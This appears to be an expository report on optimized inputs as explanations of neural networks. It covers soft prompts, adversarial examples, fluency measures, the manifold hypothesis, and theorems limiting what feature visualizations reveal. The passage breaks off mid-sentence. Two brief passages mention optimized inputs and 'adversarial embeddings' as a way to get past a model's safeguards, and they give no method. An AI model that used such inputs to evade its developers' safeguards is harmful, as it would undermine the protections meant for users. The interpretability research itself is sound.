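# Optimized inputs as explanations of neural networks: soft prompts, adversarial embeddings and feature visualizations

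## What optimized inputs are and how they differ from natural ones

An optimized input is one that a search procedure has built to make a neural network do something specific, such as activate one neuron as strongly as possible or give a particular answer. Natural inputs are the kinds of photographs and texts that the network learned from and that people normally give it. Researchers build optimized inputs to study what the parts of a network respond to, to adapt a model to a new task without retraining it, and to find ways past its safeguards. The results often look like nothing a person would produce, and researchers disagree about how much they explain.

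*Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (April 2026) describes four trained vectors. When placed before a user's message, they make Google's language model Gemma 3 4B answer almost as if the message had opened with "Be concise." Yet the words nearest to those vectors in the model's vocabulary are "London" and fragments of Bengali, Chinese and Korean, none of which relate to brevity. Understanding how both can be true requires knowing how a language model takes in text.

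### Tokens, embeddings and units

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or sometimes single bytes. Every token comes from a fixed list called the vocabulary, which has about 262,000 entries in Gemma 3, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). The model then looks each token up in a table that holds one vector, or list of numbers, for each vocabulary entry, called the token's embedding. In the 4B version of Gemma 3, this table has 675 million parameters, or roughly 2,600 per token.

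After the lookup, the network works only with vectors. It never checks that a vector came from the table, so anyone who can run the model's code can feed it any list of 2,600 numbers. The four conciseness vectors entered this way. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Between the four vectors and "London" and the other fragments, it is only about 0.09. A random direction would be about that similar to the nearest of 262,000 evenly scattered vectors, so "London" is nearest only because some word has to be.

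Each layer of the network turns these vectors into new ones, whose numbers are called activations. A unit is whichever part of the activations a researcher chooses to study. It may be a single neuron, a direction (a weighted combination of many neurons) or, in an image network, a channel (one detector applied at every position in the picture). *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on the image classifier GoogLeNet, treats both neurons and their combinations as vectors in one "activation space", and reports that random directions often seem interpretable, though less often than single neurons do.

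A common way to find directions worth studying is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network trained on the activations of the first. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, released SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models. Given an activation vector $x$, an SAE computes

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}f(x) + b_{dec}.$$

Training pushes the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ towards $x$ while penalizing the number of nonzero entries in $f(x)$. The SAE therefore has to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large dictionary. Each direction is a column of $W_{dec}$ and may correspond to a recognizable concept. It is debatable whether studying these directions is better than studying neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the neurons in a language model's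 MLP layers (the blocks that process each position separately) are as sparse a set of features as SAE directions.

### Changing the input while the weights stay fixed

Ordinary training shows a network data and adjusts its weights. Optimizing an input works the other way round: the weights stay frozen and the input changes. Suppose $f(x)$ is the activation of some unit on input $x$. The gradient $\nabla_x f(x)$ gives, for every number in the input, how fast the activation would rise if that number rose slightly. Gradient ascent takes a small step of size $\eta$ in that direction,

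$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \nabla_x f(x),$$

and repeats. If the aim is to lower a quantity, such as a task's error, the sign flips and the procedure is gradient descent. What comes out depends heavily on the kind of object $x$ is, and the literature has three main families.

Images are the oldest kind of optimized input. The optimizer typically starts from random noise and adjusts pixel values until a chosen unit in the network responds strongly. The resulting picture is called a feature visualization.

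Text is hard to optimize with small gradient steps, because a small step away from a token's embedding usually doesn't land on another token. Methods that must produce real text therefore use gradients only to shortlist replacement tokens, then test the actual substitutions. The result is often a sequence of real tokens that makes no sense to a reader. Fluency is the usual measure of how far such a string is from ordinary text. A language model assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it. The average negative logarithm of these probabilities is the text's cross-entropy, and perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy. Both are low when the model assigns the tokens high probabilities.

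Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) report in *Fluent dreaming for language models* that 12-token excerpts from the Pile, a large text corpus, have an average cross-entropy of 3.7 under the model Pythia-12B, with a standard deviation of 1.1. They count anything below 6 as within the normal range. When they searched for text that would make "dog" the most likely next token, one result was "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your", with a perplexity of 91 (a cross-entropy of about 4.5). Another began "canine reading Bh triv", ended in stray punctuation and had a perplexity of 18,840 (about 9.8). This gibberish favored "dog" by a much wider margin. Even the fluent result is hardly a sentence anyone would write, so a good fluency score shows only that text is probable under the model, not that a person would find it likely.

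Inputs in the third family don't have to be made of real tokens. A soft prompt is a sequence of vectors that a researcher trains and feeds to a frozen language model in place of token embeddings. It is usually called an "adversarial embedding" when the goal is to draw out behavior that the model's developers tried to prevent. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) points out that the search is continuous when the vectors need not match tokens, so plain gradient descent works again.

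### The prompt-tuning objective

Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, gave the method its standard form. Let $S$ be a matrix of $L$ rows and $d$ columns, where $L$ is the number of trained vectors and $d$ the length of an embedding. For a set of example inputs $x$ with correct outputs $y$, prompt tuning solves

$$\min_{S \in \mathbb{R}^{L \times d}} \; -\sum_{(x,y)} \log p_\theta\big(y \mid [S; E(x)]\big).$$

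Here $E(x)$ stands for the embeddings of the input text, $[S; E(x)]$ for the trained vectors followed by those embeddings, and $\theta$ for the model's weights, which stay fixed. The goal is to find the $L$ vectors that make the correct outputs most probable.

For the largest T5 model, which has 11 billion parameters, a soft prompt of five vectors has only 20,480 trained values. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight English comprehension tasks, prompt tuning this model with the default 100 vectors matched retraining all its weights, and even a single vector gave strong results.

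The method has changed little since. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) applies the same minimization to a model that takes images and text as one sequence, inserting one to three trained vectors between the image and the question. On 20 specialized object-detection datasets with ten labeled images each, the prompts averaged 7,168 trained values and scored 14.2 on the benchmark's accuracy measure. The best version of LoRA, a method that trains small additions to the weights, also scored 14.2 but used 174.6 million trained values. Both scores come from single runs, and scores varied by 20 to 28% between random seeds, so the paper treats the result as a tie.

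The target can be a set of correct answers or, as for the conciseness prompt, the model's own output probabilities when the written instruction was present. In both cases, the objective depends only on the outputs, so any matrix that produces the right ones scores well, wherever its rows lie. The objective has no term that favors rows near tokens that describe the task.

### Two ways of leaving natural data

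Soft prompts and unreadable strings both fall outside natural text, but in different senses, and papers often run the two together.

The vectors in a soft prompt don't correspond to any tokens, so a user can't enter them by typing text. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) observes that a language model is trained only on discrete token vectors and never learns about the space between them. It therefore suggests that the model's behavior there may be "highly jagged and unruly". *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (2026) cites earlier work that found soft prompts in regions of the embedding space distinct from those that hold natural language.

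An unreadable string combines tokens in a way that ordinary writing doesn't, but every token is in the model's vocabulary and has a trained embedding. Anyone can paste such a string into a chat window, whereas a soft prompt requires access to the model's embedding layer. An input can also be a normal sentence with a trained vector in the middle, in which case only that vector is outside the vocabulary.

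Some models, including the one in the opening case, accept images. Gemma 3, for example, turns each image into 256 vectors, which Google DeepMind calls "soft tokens", and passes them to the language model alongside the text. Such models routinely receive vectors that match no word, so a soft prompt is not foreign to them merely because it matches no word. Comparing a soft prompt with the vocabulary cannot show whether it resembles the image vectors.

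The first departure has no counterpart in images themselves. An image is a grid of color intensities, and any grid within the allowed range can be stored and displayed. An optimized image can therefore be unnatural only in its arrangement, as an unreadable string is. Without constraints, optimizers readily produce such images. *Feature Visualization* shows that simple gradient ascent ends in noise and fine repeating patterns that strongly excite the unit but do not occur in real life.

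Some newer methods reintroduce the vocabulary problem in a different way. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), a study of image-generating diffusion models, optimizes the compressed code that a decoder network turns into an image. Most values in such codes fall between −3 and 3. Values outside that range were rare in the decoder's training, and codes that contain them produce images that are oversaturated and overexposed, even though every pixel is still valid.

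### The "natural-data manifold"

Papers often describe these differences by calling an input "off-manifold". A manifold is a space that looks flat from close up, as the Earth's surface does to someone standing on it. The manifold hypothesis holds that natural data lie near a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the thousands of numbers that make up each item. This is intuitively plausible for photographs, because turning the camera slightly or dimming the light gradually changes one natural image into another, while most random changes to the pixels produce static.

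The claim that data "lie on a smooth low-dimensional manifold" places almost no constraint on a finite dataset unless it also limits the manifold's volume, how sharply it bends and how closely its separate parts approach each other. *Almost-Isometric Embeddings of Graphs into Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) proves that any finite set of points, with any distances between them, fits onto some smooth closed two-dimensional surface with arbitrarily little distortion, provided the surface may have as many holes and whatever geometry the data require.

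Text adds another difficulty because it is discrete, so no path of small changes leads from one sentence to the next. When Thompson and colleagues write that "fluent language is a small manifold in prompt space", they mean that readable prompts are a tiny share of all possible ones, which is true but doesn't involve a smooth surface. Other authors use "manifold" to refer to the table of token embeddings or to activations deeper in the network.

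*Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, NeurIPS 2025) directly tests whether the neighborhood of each token in the embedding table is a smooth manifold of limited curvature. On a flat surface of dimension $k$, the number of evenly spread points within distance $r$ of a given point grows like $r^k$, so a plot of the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of the distance is a straight line with slope $k$. Robinson and colleagues counted each token's neighbors at increasing distances and checked whether the slope changed. A significant change, at a threshold of one in a thousand, rejects the manifold hypothesis for that token. They also tested a looser structure, a "fiber bundle", which permits the slope to fall with distance but never to rise.

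| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Reject the manifold hypothesis | Reject the fiber bundle hypothesis (short range / long range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 / 7 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 / 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 / 2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 / 0 |

Robinson and colleagues write in their abstract that the test "frequently" rejects. Rejections did occur in all four models, but for only about one token in a thousand. A few are enough for the paper's main claim, because a surface with even one irregular point is not a manifold. The counts alone would still be weak evidence, because without a correction for running so many tests, a threshold of one in a thousand would produce about 50 rejections in GPT2 by chance. The minimum p-values reported for each model, which the researchers state allow for multiple testing, are stronger evidence. They range from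 about 5 × 10⁻⁹ to 3 × 10⁻⁷. Robinson and colleagues also found that the estimated dimension varies widely from token to token, which would not happen on a single manifold.

The paper acknowledges that a rejection may mean the surface is sharply curved at that token rather than broken, and that passing the test does not show that a token sits on a manifold. The authors also predict that prompts containing irregular tokens will get less stable answers, but they leave testing this to future work.

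*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) keeps a weaker version of the hypothesis. It assumes only that embeddings lie near a smooth surface within each small neighborhood of meaning, with no single surface for the whole vocabulary. Deeper in the network, the evidence favors smoothness. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) measured the hidden states of GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models and found them near a gently curved surface of about 15 to 22 dimensions, in spaces of 768 to 2,048. The results are compatible because token embeddings are a fixed table of isolated points, while hidden states are the activations a model produces as it processes text.

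Calling a soft prompt off-manifold therefore requires specifying a space and a measurement. At the input, we can measure distance from the token embeddings. For activations, *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* uses the reconstruction error of an SAE trained on natural text, on the reasoning that the model seldom produces activations the SAE cannot reconstruct. Because an SAE reconstructs even familiar activations imperfectly, the paper compares this error with a baseline from random tokens.

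## What an optimized input could be evidence for

An input's distance from natural data is a property of the input, and whether it reveals anything about the model depends on the conclusion being drawn. Researchers draw four different conclusions from optimized inputs, often without separating them, and each needs its own evidence.

### Four claims

An *existence claim* is a claim that some input makes the model behave in a given way. For example, the conciseness prompt supports the claim that four vectors can make Gemma 3 4B answer briefly. A researcher can prove this by running the model with those vectors and measuring the length of its answers. One input that works is enough, however strange it is. A failed search is much weaker evidence that no such input exists, because the search may have missed one.

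A *selectivity claim* is a claim that a unit responds to a given pattern. *Feature Visualization* gathers evidence for one about unit 143 in GoogLeNet's layer mixed4a. The first optimized image had eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. When the optimizer had to produce several different images, some had no eyes and one had upward curves, so fur texture became the better guess. Photographs that activated the unit were broadly consistent with this, and one of them showed a spoon with a texture and color like dog fur. A selectivity claim covers inputs with and without the pattern, so supporting one requires a wide sample of both.

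An *ordinary-use claim* is that the model handles natural inputs by the mechanism the optimized input displays. For the same unit, the claim might be that GoogLeNet recognizes dogs in photographs partly by their fur. The unit's selectivity for fur doesn't establish this, because later layers could ignore its output. Supporting the claim requires showing that the units the optimized image activates are also active when the network processes photographs of dogs, and that switching them off changes the network's answer.

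A *description claim* is the claim that a person can learn what an optimized input does from a given text or picture. "Be concise" is a good description of the four vectors, and "London" is a bad one even though "London" is the nearest word. A plug-in test checks the claim directly by replacing the optimized input with the description and measuring how much of the effect remains.

A single optimized input can establish the existence claim even when the other three claims are false. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Don't trust your eyes* by adding a unit to an image classifier. The unit copies a feather detector when the input is a photograph and a donut detector when the input looks optimized. Optimizing an image for this unit produces a donut, and that image does activate the unit, so the existence claim holds. But the unit responds to feathers in photographs, and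 the donut pathway plays no part in how the network processes them. Anyone who described the unit as a donut detector would wrongly expect it to respond to a photograph of a donut. Because the researchers built this circuit deliberately, it shows only that the existence claim can hold when the others fail. Experiments have to determine how far this happens in ordinary networks.

### Causes and correlates

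The main argument for counting optimized inputs as explanations is that they separate what causes an activation from what merely accompanies it. In photographs, the two often appear together. *Feature Visualization* describes a GoogLeNet unit whose strongest dataset examples suggest that it detects baseballs, while the optimized image suggests that it detects stripes. A second unit might detect animal faces or only snouts, and a third might detect clouds or anything fluffy.

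The separation follows from how gradient ascent works. If the outline of a ball has no effect on the unit, the gradient won't add one to the image. A search through photographs can't separate the stripes from the outline, because the photographs with the right stripes also have the ball. In this respect, optimization resembles an experiment, in which the researcher changes one thing at a time, while a dataset search resembles an observational study.

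Optimization can also produce inputs that no corpus contains. A researcher can use it to find how a particular picture would have to change to activate an additional neuron, or to follow a feature as it develops during training. A fixed set of photographs may contain no suitable picture for either purpose. Optimization is useful for studying rare failures too, since the text that triggers one may never have been written.

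But the article acknowledges a drawback to this freedom. Researchers need constraints to suppress the noise that plain gradient ascent produces, and strong constraints can bring back the misleading correlations that optimization was supposed to remove. The argument from causes therefore supports existence claims well. For selectivity, it supplies a hypothesis, such as that the unit is selective for stripes rather than baseballs, which still needs testing on natural images.

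A related argument is that adversarial examples can serve as explanations. These are natural inputs with a small alteration, often too faint for a person to notice, that makes a model give a wrong answer. *Explainable Information Retrieval* (2022), a survey of ways to explain search systems, observes that such an input shows how small a change is enough to alter the prediction. It is therefore a contrastive explanation, which accounts for one outcome by comparing it with another. Counterfactual explanations do the same for people affected by a decision, for example by telling a rejected borrower that $5,000 more income would have secured the loan. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identified conditions under which popular methods for generating adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations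 are equivalent.

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, treat this equivalence as an apparent paradox, because the two procedures are formally the same, yet one seems to explain the decision and the other only to break the model. They answer that the difference lies in what the change means. A borrower knows what $5,000 of income is, but nobody can say what a faint change spread over thousands of pixels means. In this report's terms, both inputs establish an existence claim, but only the counterfactual comes with a description. Browne and Swift conclude that satisfactory explanations of deep networks will require a way to interpret what their hidden layers represent.

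### Patterns that people cannot see

A change that means nothing to a person may still mean something to the network. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that adversarial examples exploit patterns that really do predict the right answer in natural data. They define a feature as any function $f$ from inputs to numbers, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes labeled $y = \pm 1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label,

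$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0,$$

and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst small perturbation $\delta$ from an allowed set $\Delta$,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} \, y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

A useful but non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second for every $\gamma$. It helps the model on ordinary images, but an attacker can make it mislead the model by changing the image in a way that people can't see.

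To test whether such features exist, the researchers took each training image, picked a target class at random, and altered the image slightly until a standard network assigned it to that class. They then relabeled the image with the target class. To a person, the resulting images look mislabeled, with dogs marked as ships, for example. A new network trained only on these images correctly classified 63.3% of unaltered test images on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and 87.9% on a restricted version of ImageNet. Networks trained on the original data scored 95.3% and 96.6%.

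A harsher version always gave each class the same wrong label, so every dog image, for example, was labeled a cat. A network that learned only from the visible animal would call real dogs cats and score close to zero. The trained networks scored 43.7% and 64.4%, so they must have learned something from the invisible alterations that also worked on natural photographs.

This result is the best evidence that a strange optimized input can bear on an ordinary-use claim. It falls slightly short of proof because it shows that the patterns are sufficient for classifying photographs, not how much a normally trained network relies on them. For description claims, the result is discouraging. Ilyas and colleagues write that as long as models use non-robust features, we can't expect explanations "that are both human-meaningful and faithful to the models themselves". They add that methods which force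 an explanation to look natural hide features the model uses. That criticism applies to any feature visualization that its creator has adjusted to look natural.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) gives a more hopeful view of interpretation. It distinguishes two kinds of non-robust features: those that are accidents of a dataset, and those that respond to small patterns that look meaningless but are entangled with the robust features people recognize. If many non-robust features are of the second kind, a perturbation can look like noise and still relate to something people have a name for.

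Some adversarial examples don't use features of the data. Ilyas and colleagues allowed for this, and Crawford, Khanna and colleagues measured it in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026). They first repeated the relabeling experiment on CIFAR-10 and got similar results, 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones. Then they trained four more networks of the same design from different random starting points. If an attack on the original network also changes the output of these four, it has probably altered a pattern that any such network would learn from the data. If their outputs stay the same, the attack has found a flaw in the original network's weights, which the researchers call an "adversarial bug".

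Several results support the distinction. Crawford and colleagues built attacks designed not to transfer to the other networks. Training on these attacks with random targets gave 11.3% accuracy, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. The attacks were also fragile. After the small random crops, rotations and color shifts used in training, about 86% of the images returned to their correct class, whereas 95% of ordinary attack images kept the attacker's label.

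The mix of the two types depends on how much the attacker may change the image. When each color value could change by at most 3 steps out of 255, 39.6% of successful attacks moved the four networks' average output by less than a tenth of the typical distance between the two classes. With a limit of 8 steps, only 0.2% did. Crawford and colleagues think the two types lie on a continuum and warn that the method may fail where performance varies a lot between training runs.

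Researchers can apply this test to an optimized input by trying it on retrained copies of the network. An input that works only on the original still shows that the original behaves that way, but it is poor evidence of a pattern in the data. Few researchers could afford to train copies of a large language model.

Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, objects to treating signal and noise as the only options. A pattern can also be an artifact, produced by the interaction between an instrument and the world. A lens flare in a photograph carries information about where the light was, though there was no flare in the scene. Similarly, while living in Germany, Buckner had visual migraines only when cycling through one forest, where sunlight flickered between the trees, so the migraine aura perfectly predicted the forest without being a feature of it.

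Ilyas and colleagues measured accuracy on test images, which can't rule out artifacts because artifacts can also be predictive. Buckner proposes other checks. Researchers can trace which design choices produce a pattern, test whether very different methods all find it, or intervene. For example, treating the migraine removes the aura without changing the trees, which shows that the aura is an artifact. Four networks of identical design are a weak version of the second check, because they would share any artifact that the design creates. Ilyas and colleagues ran a stronger version, in which five different architectures learned from the relabeled images. The original attacks most often fooled the architectures that learned most from these images.

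Buckner also warns against dismissing a pattern just because people can't see it. Some birds have an extra type of color receptor and see strong contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to us, and those contrasts are real.

Artifacts matter less for explaining a network than for science. If a classifier recognizes lamps by their lens flares, an optimized image full of flares correctly shows how the classifier works, though it would be a mistake to conclude that lamps themselves have flares.

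### What the highest and lowest points leave open

The main argument against using these inputs as explanations is mathematical. An ideal feature visualization is the input that maximizes a unit's activation, and knowing where a function peaks reveals very little about its values elsewhere. Geirhos and colleagues proved theorems that formalize this argument.

Let $f$ be a unit's activation, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, for inputs whose $d$ numbers also lie between 0 and 1. The user gets more than a normal feature visualization provides, namely the exact inputs at which $f$ is lowest and highest and its values there:

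$$\Phi(f) = (x_{\min},\, x_{\max},\, f_{\min},\, f_{\max}).$$

A decoder $D$ is any rule that turns these four items into a prediction of $f$ for every input. It can represent a computer program or a person looking at pictures. The error $\lVert f - D(\Phi(f)) \rVert_\infty$ is the largest gap between the decoder's prediction and the true value of $f$ over all inputs.

For any $f$, a user can keep the error to at most $(f_{\max} - f_{\min})/2$ with a decoder that ignores the pictures and always guesses the midpoint between the lowest and highest values (*Proposition 1*).

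By *Theorem 1*, no decoder can guarantee anything better. For every decoder and every $f$ in a given class, the class contains another function $f'$ with the same visualization, $\Phi(f') = \Phi(f)$, for which the decoder's error is at least $(f'_{\max} - f'_{\min})/2$. This holds for the class of all functions, and also for neural networks, networks trained to minimize their average error, piecewise affine functions (made of straight pieces), and monotonic functions (which only rise or only fall).

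*Theorem 2* concerns an easier task, deciding whether the activation at a new input is closer to the maximum or to the minimum. For the same classes of functions, and also for convex functions, every decoder again gives the wrong answer at some input for some $f'$ with an identical visualization. The only exception is a constant function.

Two functions on the interval from 0 to 1 show why. Both start at 0 when $x = 0$, rise all the way and end at 1 when $x = 1$, so their visualizations are identical. The late riser climbs in a straight line to only 0.1 at $x = 0.9$ and then shoots up. The early riser has already reached 0.9 at $x = 0.1$ and then climbs slowly. Halfway along, their values are

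$$f_{\text{late}}(0.5) = 0.1 \times \frac{0.5}{0.9} \approx 0.06, \qquad f_{\text{early}}(0.5) = 0.9 + 0.1 \times \frac{0.4}{0.9} \approx 0.94.$$

A user who knows only the visualization must make the same guess for both. The values are about 0.89 apart, so any guess misses one of them by at least 0.44. Moving the bends closer to the corners raises this lower bound towards 0.5, the error that Proposition 1 allows for a user who hasn't seen the pictures. The example also illustrates Theorem 2, since one value is close to the minimum and the other is close to the maximum.

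The table gives Geirhos and colleagues' results for each kind of knowledge a user might have about the function. An affine function is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. "No" means that, apart from a few special cases, every function in the class has a lookalike in the same class that makes the decoder fail.

| What the user knows about $f$ | Predict $f(x)$ exactly? | Predict $f(x)$ within a chosen error? | Tell whether $f(x)$ is nearer the maximum or minimum? |
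|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (black box) | No | No | No |
| Neural network | No | No | No |
| Network trained to minimize average error | No | No | No |
| Slope never exceeds a known limit $L$ | No | No | Only for small $L$ |
| Piecewise affine | No | No | No |
| Monotonic | No | No | No |
| Convex | No | No | No |
| Affine, more than one input | No | No | No |
| Affine, one input | Yes | Yes | Yes |
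| Constant | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The row for affine functions of several inputs is the most surprising, because nothing about such functions is hidden or complicated. Take an image of two pixels, each between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright), and two units that compute $0.9x_1 + 0.1(1-x_2)$ and $0.1x_1 + 0.9(1-x_2)$. Both units give their highest output when the first pixel is bright and the second is dark, and their lowest when the first is dark and the second is bright. When both pixels are bright, however, the first unit gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1.

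This example shows a limitation of the argument from causes. The optimized image leaves out whatever has no effect on the unit, but it shows a trivial cause as strongly as an important one. This happens partly because pixel values are limited. Geirhos and colleagues note that, for affine functions, the best input would be proportional to the weights if pixel values had no limits, and that a suitable penalty during optimization might reveal the weights even with limits.

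The proofs do not require the inputs to be images. The function could also be the probability that a language model gives a certain answer, with $x$ being the entries of a soft prompt, rescaled to a fixed range. Finding the best prompt would not reveal how the model responds to other prompts.

### How far the theorems reach

The theorems concern whether a user can predict the unit's response to new inputs, which a selectivity claim requires. They don't affect existence claims, since the unit does reach its maximum at the optimized input. Few defenders of the method promised that pictures alone would make the unit predictable. Geirhos and colleagues quote the concession in *Feature Visualization* that the method by itself "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding".

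The results also concern the worst case. They guarantee that a misleading lookalike exists for almost any unit, but not how often training produces one. Geirhos and colleagues leave that as an open problem, but argue that their counterexamples are at least simple functions that training could plausibly find. This is a fair reply to the objection that the counterexamples are contrived, though networks may still rarely learn such functions.

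There is some evidence that optimized images are more informative about real units than they would be in the worst case. In earlier experiments that Geirhos and colleagues discuss, people who had seen a unit's optimized images could pick which of two photographs activated it strongly more often than chance. The test was easy, because one photograph had an extremely high activation and the other an extremely low one. This success is consistent with the theorem, since an observer who is right about one unit would be wrong about its lookalike and has no known way to tell in advance which of the two they are looking at.

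In practice, users usually have dataset examples as well as the two extreme inputs, and how much these examples help depends on how users choose them. The few that activate a unit most add little, because two simple functions can share their top five or ten peaks and differ near those peaks. A random sample is much more useful. Suppose an optimized image suggests the rule that a unit's activation is above its midpoint exactly when a photograph contains fur. If the rule is right for all of 300 photographs drawn at random, its error rate on photographs drawn the same way is below 1% with 95% confidence, whatever function the unit computes. For a unit that rarely fires, the rule that it never fires could pass the same test, so the sample must also include enough photographs that activate it.

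Such a test uses the optimized image to form a hypothesis and the photographs to check it. This fits the advice of Geirhos and colleagues to use feature visualizations for exploration rather than confirmation, and always alongside other methods, including dataset examples.

Users may also know something about the network itself. The decoder in the theorems has no access to the weights, but a researcher with the model can read them, trace which earlier units feed the one under study, and switch units off. Anyone who inspected the donut circuit's wiring would easily notice it, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that a known trick of this kind is easy to detect. The table also shows why such knowledge matters, since prediction becomes possible only once the user knows a great deal about the function. Geirhos and colleagues suggest building networks whose structure guarantees some of that knowledge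 from the start.

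## Making an image that drives a unit, and what constraints add

The theorems of Geirhos and colleagues assume that the user has the exact input that maximizes a unit's activation. Real feature visualizations show only the input where gradient ascent stopped, usually under constraints that a researcher added to make the image readable.

### Climbing from noise

The researcher first decides what to maximize. *Feature Visualization* lists a single neuron at one position, a channel, a whole layer and an output class as options, and mostly uses channels. For a class, the target can be its raw score $S_c$ or its probability, which depends on the scores of all classes:

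$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}.$$

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) maximized the class score rather than the probability $P_c$, because an optimizer can raise $P_c$ just by lowering the scores of other classes. They also found that optimizing $P_c$ produced worse images. *Feature Visualization* reports the same result but adds that probabilities may simply be harder to optimize.

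Gradient ascent from random noise then raises the activation, but it also fills the image with the fine repeating patterns mentioned earlier. Tuning the step size doesn't remove them. With enough steps, traces of what the unit detects in photographs also appear, but the patterns dominate.

These patterns seem to come partly from the way image networks shrink their input. Many layers skip positions or merge neighboring ones, and a gradient passing back through such a layer picks up a checkerboard pattern. *Feature Visualization* also describes the patterns as closely related to adversarial examples.

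Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) introduced the method as "activation maximization" in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. Their networks were small and had learned from handwritten digits or from patches of natural images 12 pixels wide. The only constraint was a fixed norm. After every step, they rescaled the image to the average norm of the training images. Nine random starts mostly led to the same pattern for a given unit. They also fed each unit's pattern to the other units and found that it mostly excited the unit it was made for.

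Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They replaced the fixed norm with a penalty on the image's squared length, and the resulting images showed several aspects of a class together.

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved images that people could not recognize but that an ImageNet network assigned to a class with over 99% confidence. Their search mutated images at random and kept the highest scorer for each class. When pixels mutated independently, the search reached 99% confidence for only 45 classes, and the median confidence after 20,000 generations was 21.59%. When a small program drew each image from pixel coordinates, a method that favors symmetry and repetition, the median reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations. Both searches used the same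 classifier, so the gap came from how they represented images.

The more regular images often contained many copies of a distinctive part of the class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball. Removing some of the copies slightly lowered the classifier's confidence in many images, so the drawing program's tendency to repeat shapes doesn't fully explain the repetition.

### Penalties, shifts and frequencies

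Many remedies subtract a penalty $R(x)$ for unnatural images from the activation $f(x)$, with a weight $\lambda$ that sets its strength:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; f(x) - \lambda R(x).$$

A common choice for $R$ is total variation, the sum of the differences between neighboring pixels. It suppresses static, but it also penalizes edges, which may be necessary to activate the unit. Blurring the image at every step has a similar effect, though a filter that preserves edges helps somewhat.

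Random transformations shift, resize and rotate the image slightly before each optimization step, so a pattern that drives the unit only at one exact pixel alignment no longer works reliably. *Feature Visualization* shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, scales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and then shifts it again by up to 8 pixels.

The article's other main technique changes the coordinates of the search. Any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and the optimizer adjusts these waves instead of the pixels. The technique scales the waves so that coarse and fine ones carry equal energy, and it removes the usual correlations between colors. Every image remains reachable and $f$ has the same peaks, but the direction of steepest ascent changes, so the optimizer is likely to reach a different peak. The article leaves open whether the technique only speeds up the optimization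 or also acts as a constraint. Without any other constraints, it does reduce the fine patterns.

This Fourier method works less well on newer networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, used it to draw all 1,000 ImageNet classes for a vision transformer and found far more energy in the high frequencies than photographs have. They did not see this in older networks. Their own method, MACO, writes the waves as

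$$z = r\,e^{i\varphi},$$

where the magnitude $r$ is the strength of each wave and the phase $\varphi$ determines where its crests fall. People recognize objects mainly by phase. MACO therefore fixes $r$ at its average over ImageNet and optimizes only $\varphi$, while adding noise and random crops.

The researchers then removed these parts one at a time for FlexiViT, another vision transformer. A lower FID means that a set of pictures is closer to natural images of the same classes.

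| Method | FID | Class score reached |
|---|---|---|
| MACO with crops and noise | 208.1 | 5.05 |
| MACO with noise only | 299.2 | 8.18 |
| MACO with neither | 324.5 | 11.7 |
| Fourier with transformations | 259.0 | 3.22 |
| Fourier without transformations | 312.5 | 12.4 |

Every constraint that Fel and colleagues removed raised the class score and made the images look less natural. Full MACO beat the full Fourier method on both measures, so a well-chosen constraint lowers activation less than a poor one, but still lowers it somewhat. They also acknowledge that a network may rely on a pattern whose spectrum isn't natural. MACO could not reproduce such a pattern faithfully.

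### Letting another model supply the naturalness

A generative prior restricts the search further, to images that are likely according to a second network. In one version, the optimizer adjusts the short code that an image generator turns into a picture, so every candidate is a picture the generator can produce. *Feature Visualization* reports that learned priors give the most photorealistic results, but that it may be unclear what came from the network under study and what from the prior.

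Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that ordinary penalties raise the same problem. Maximizing $f(x) - \lambda R(x)$ is the same as maximizing

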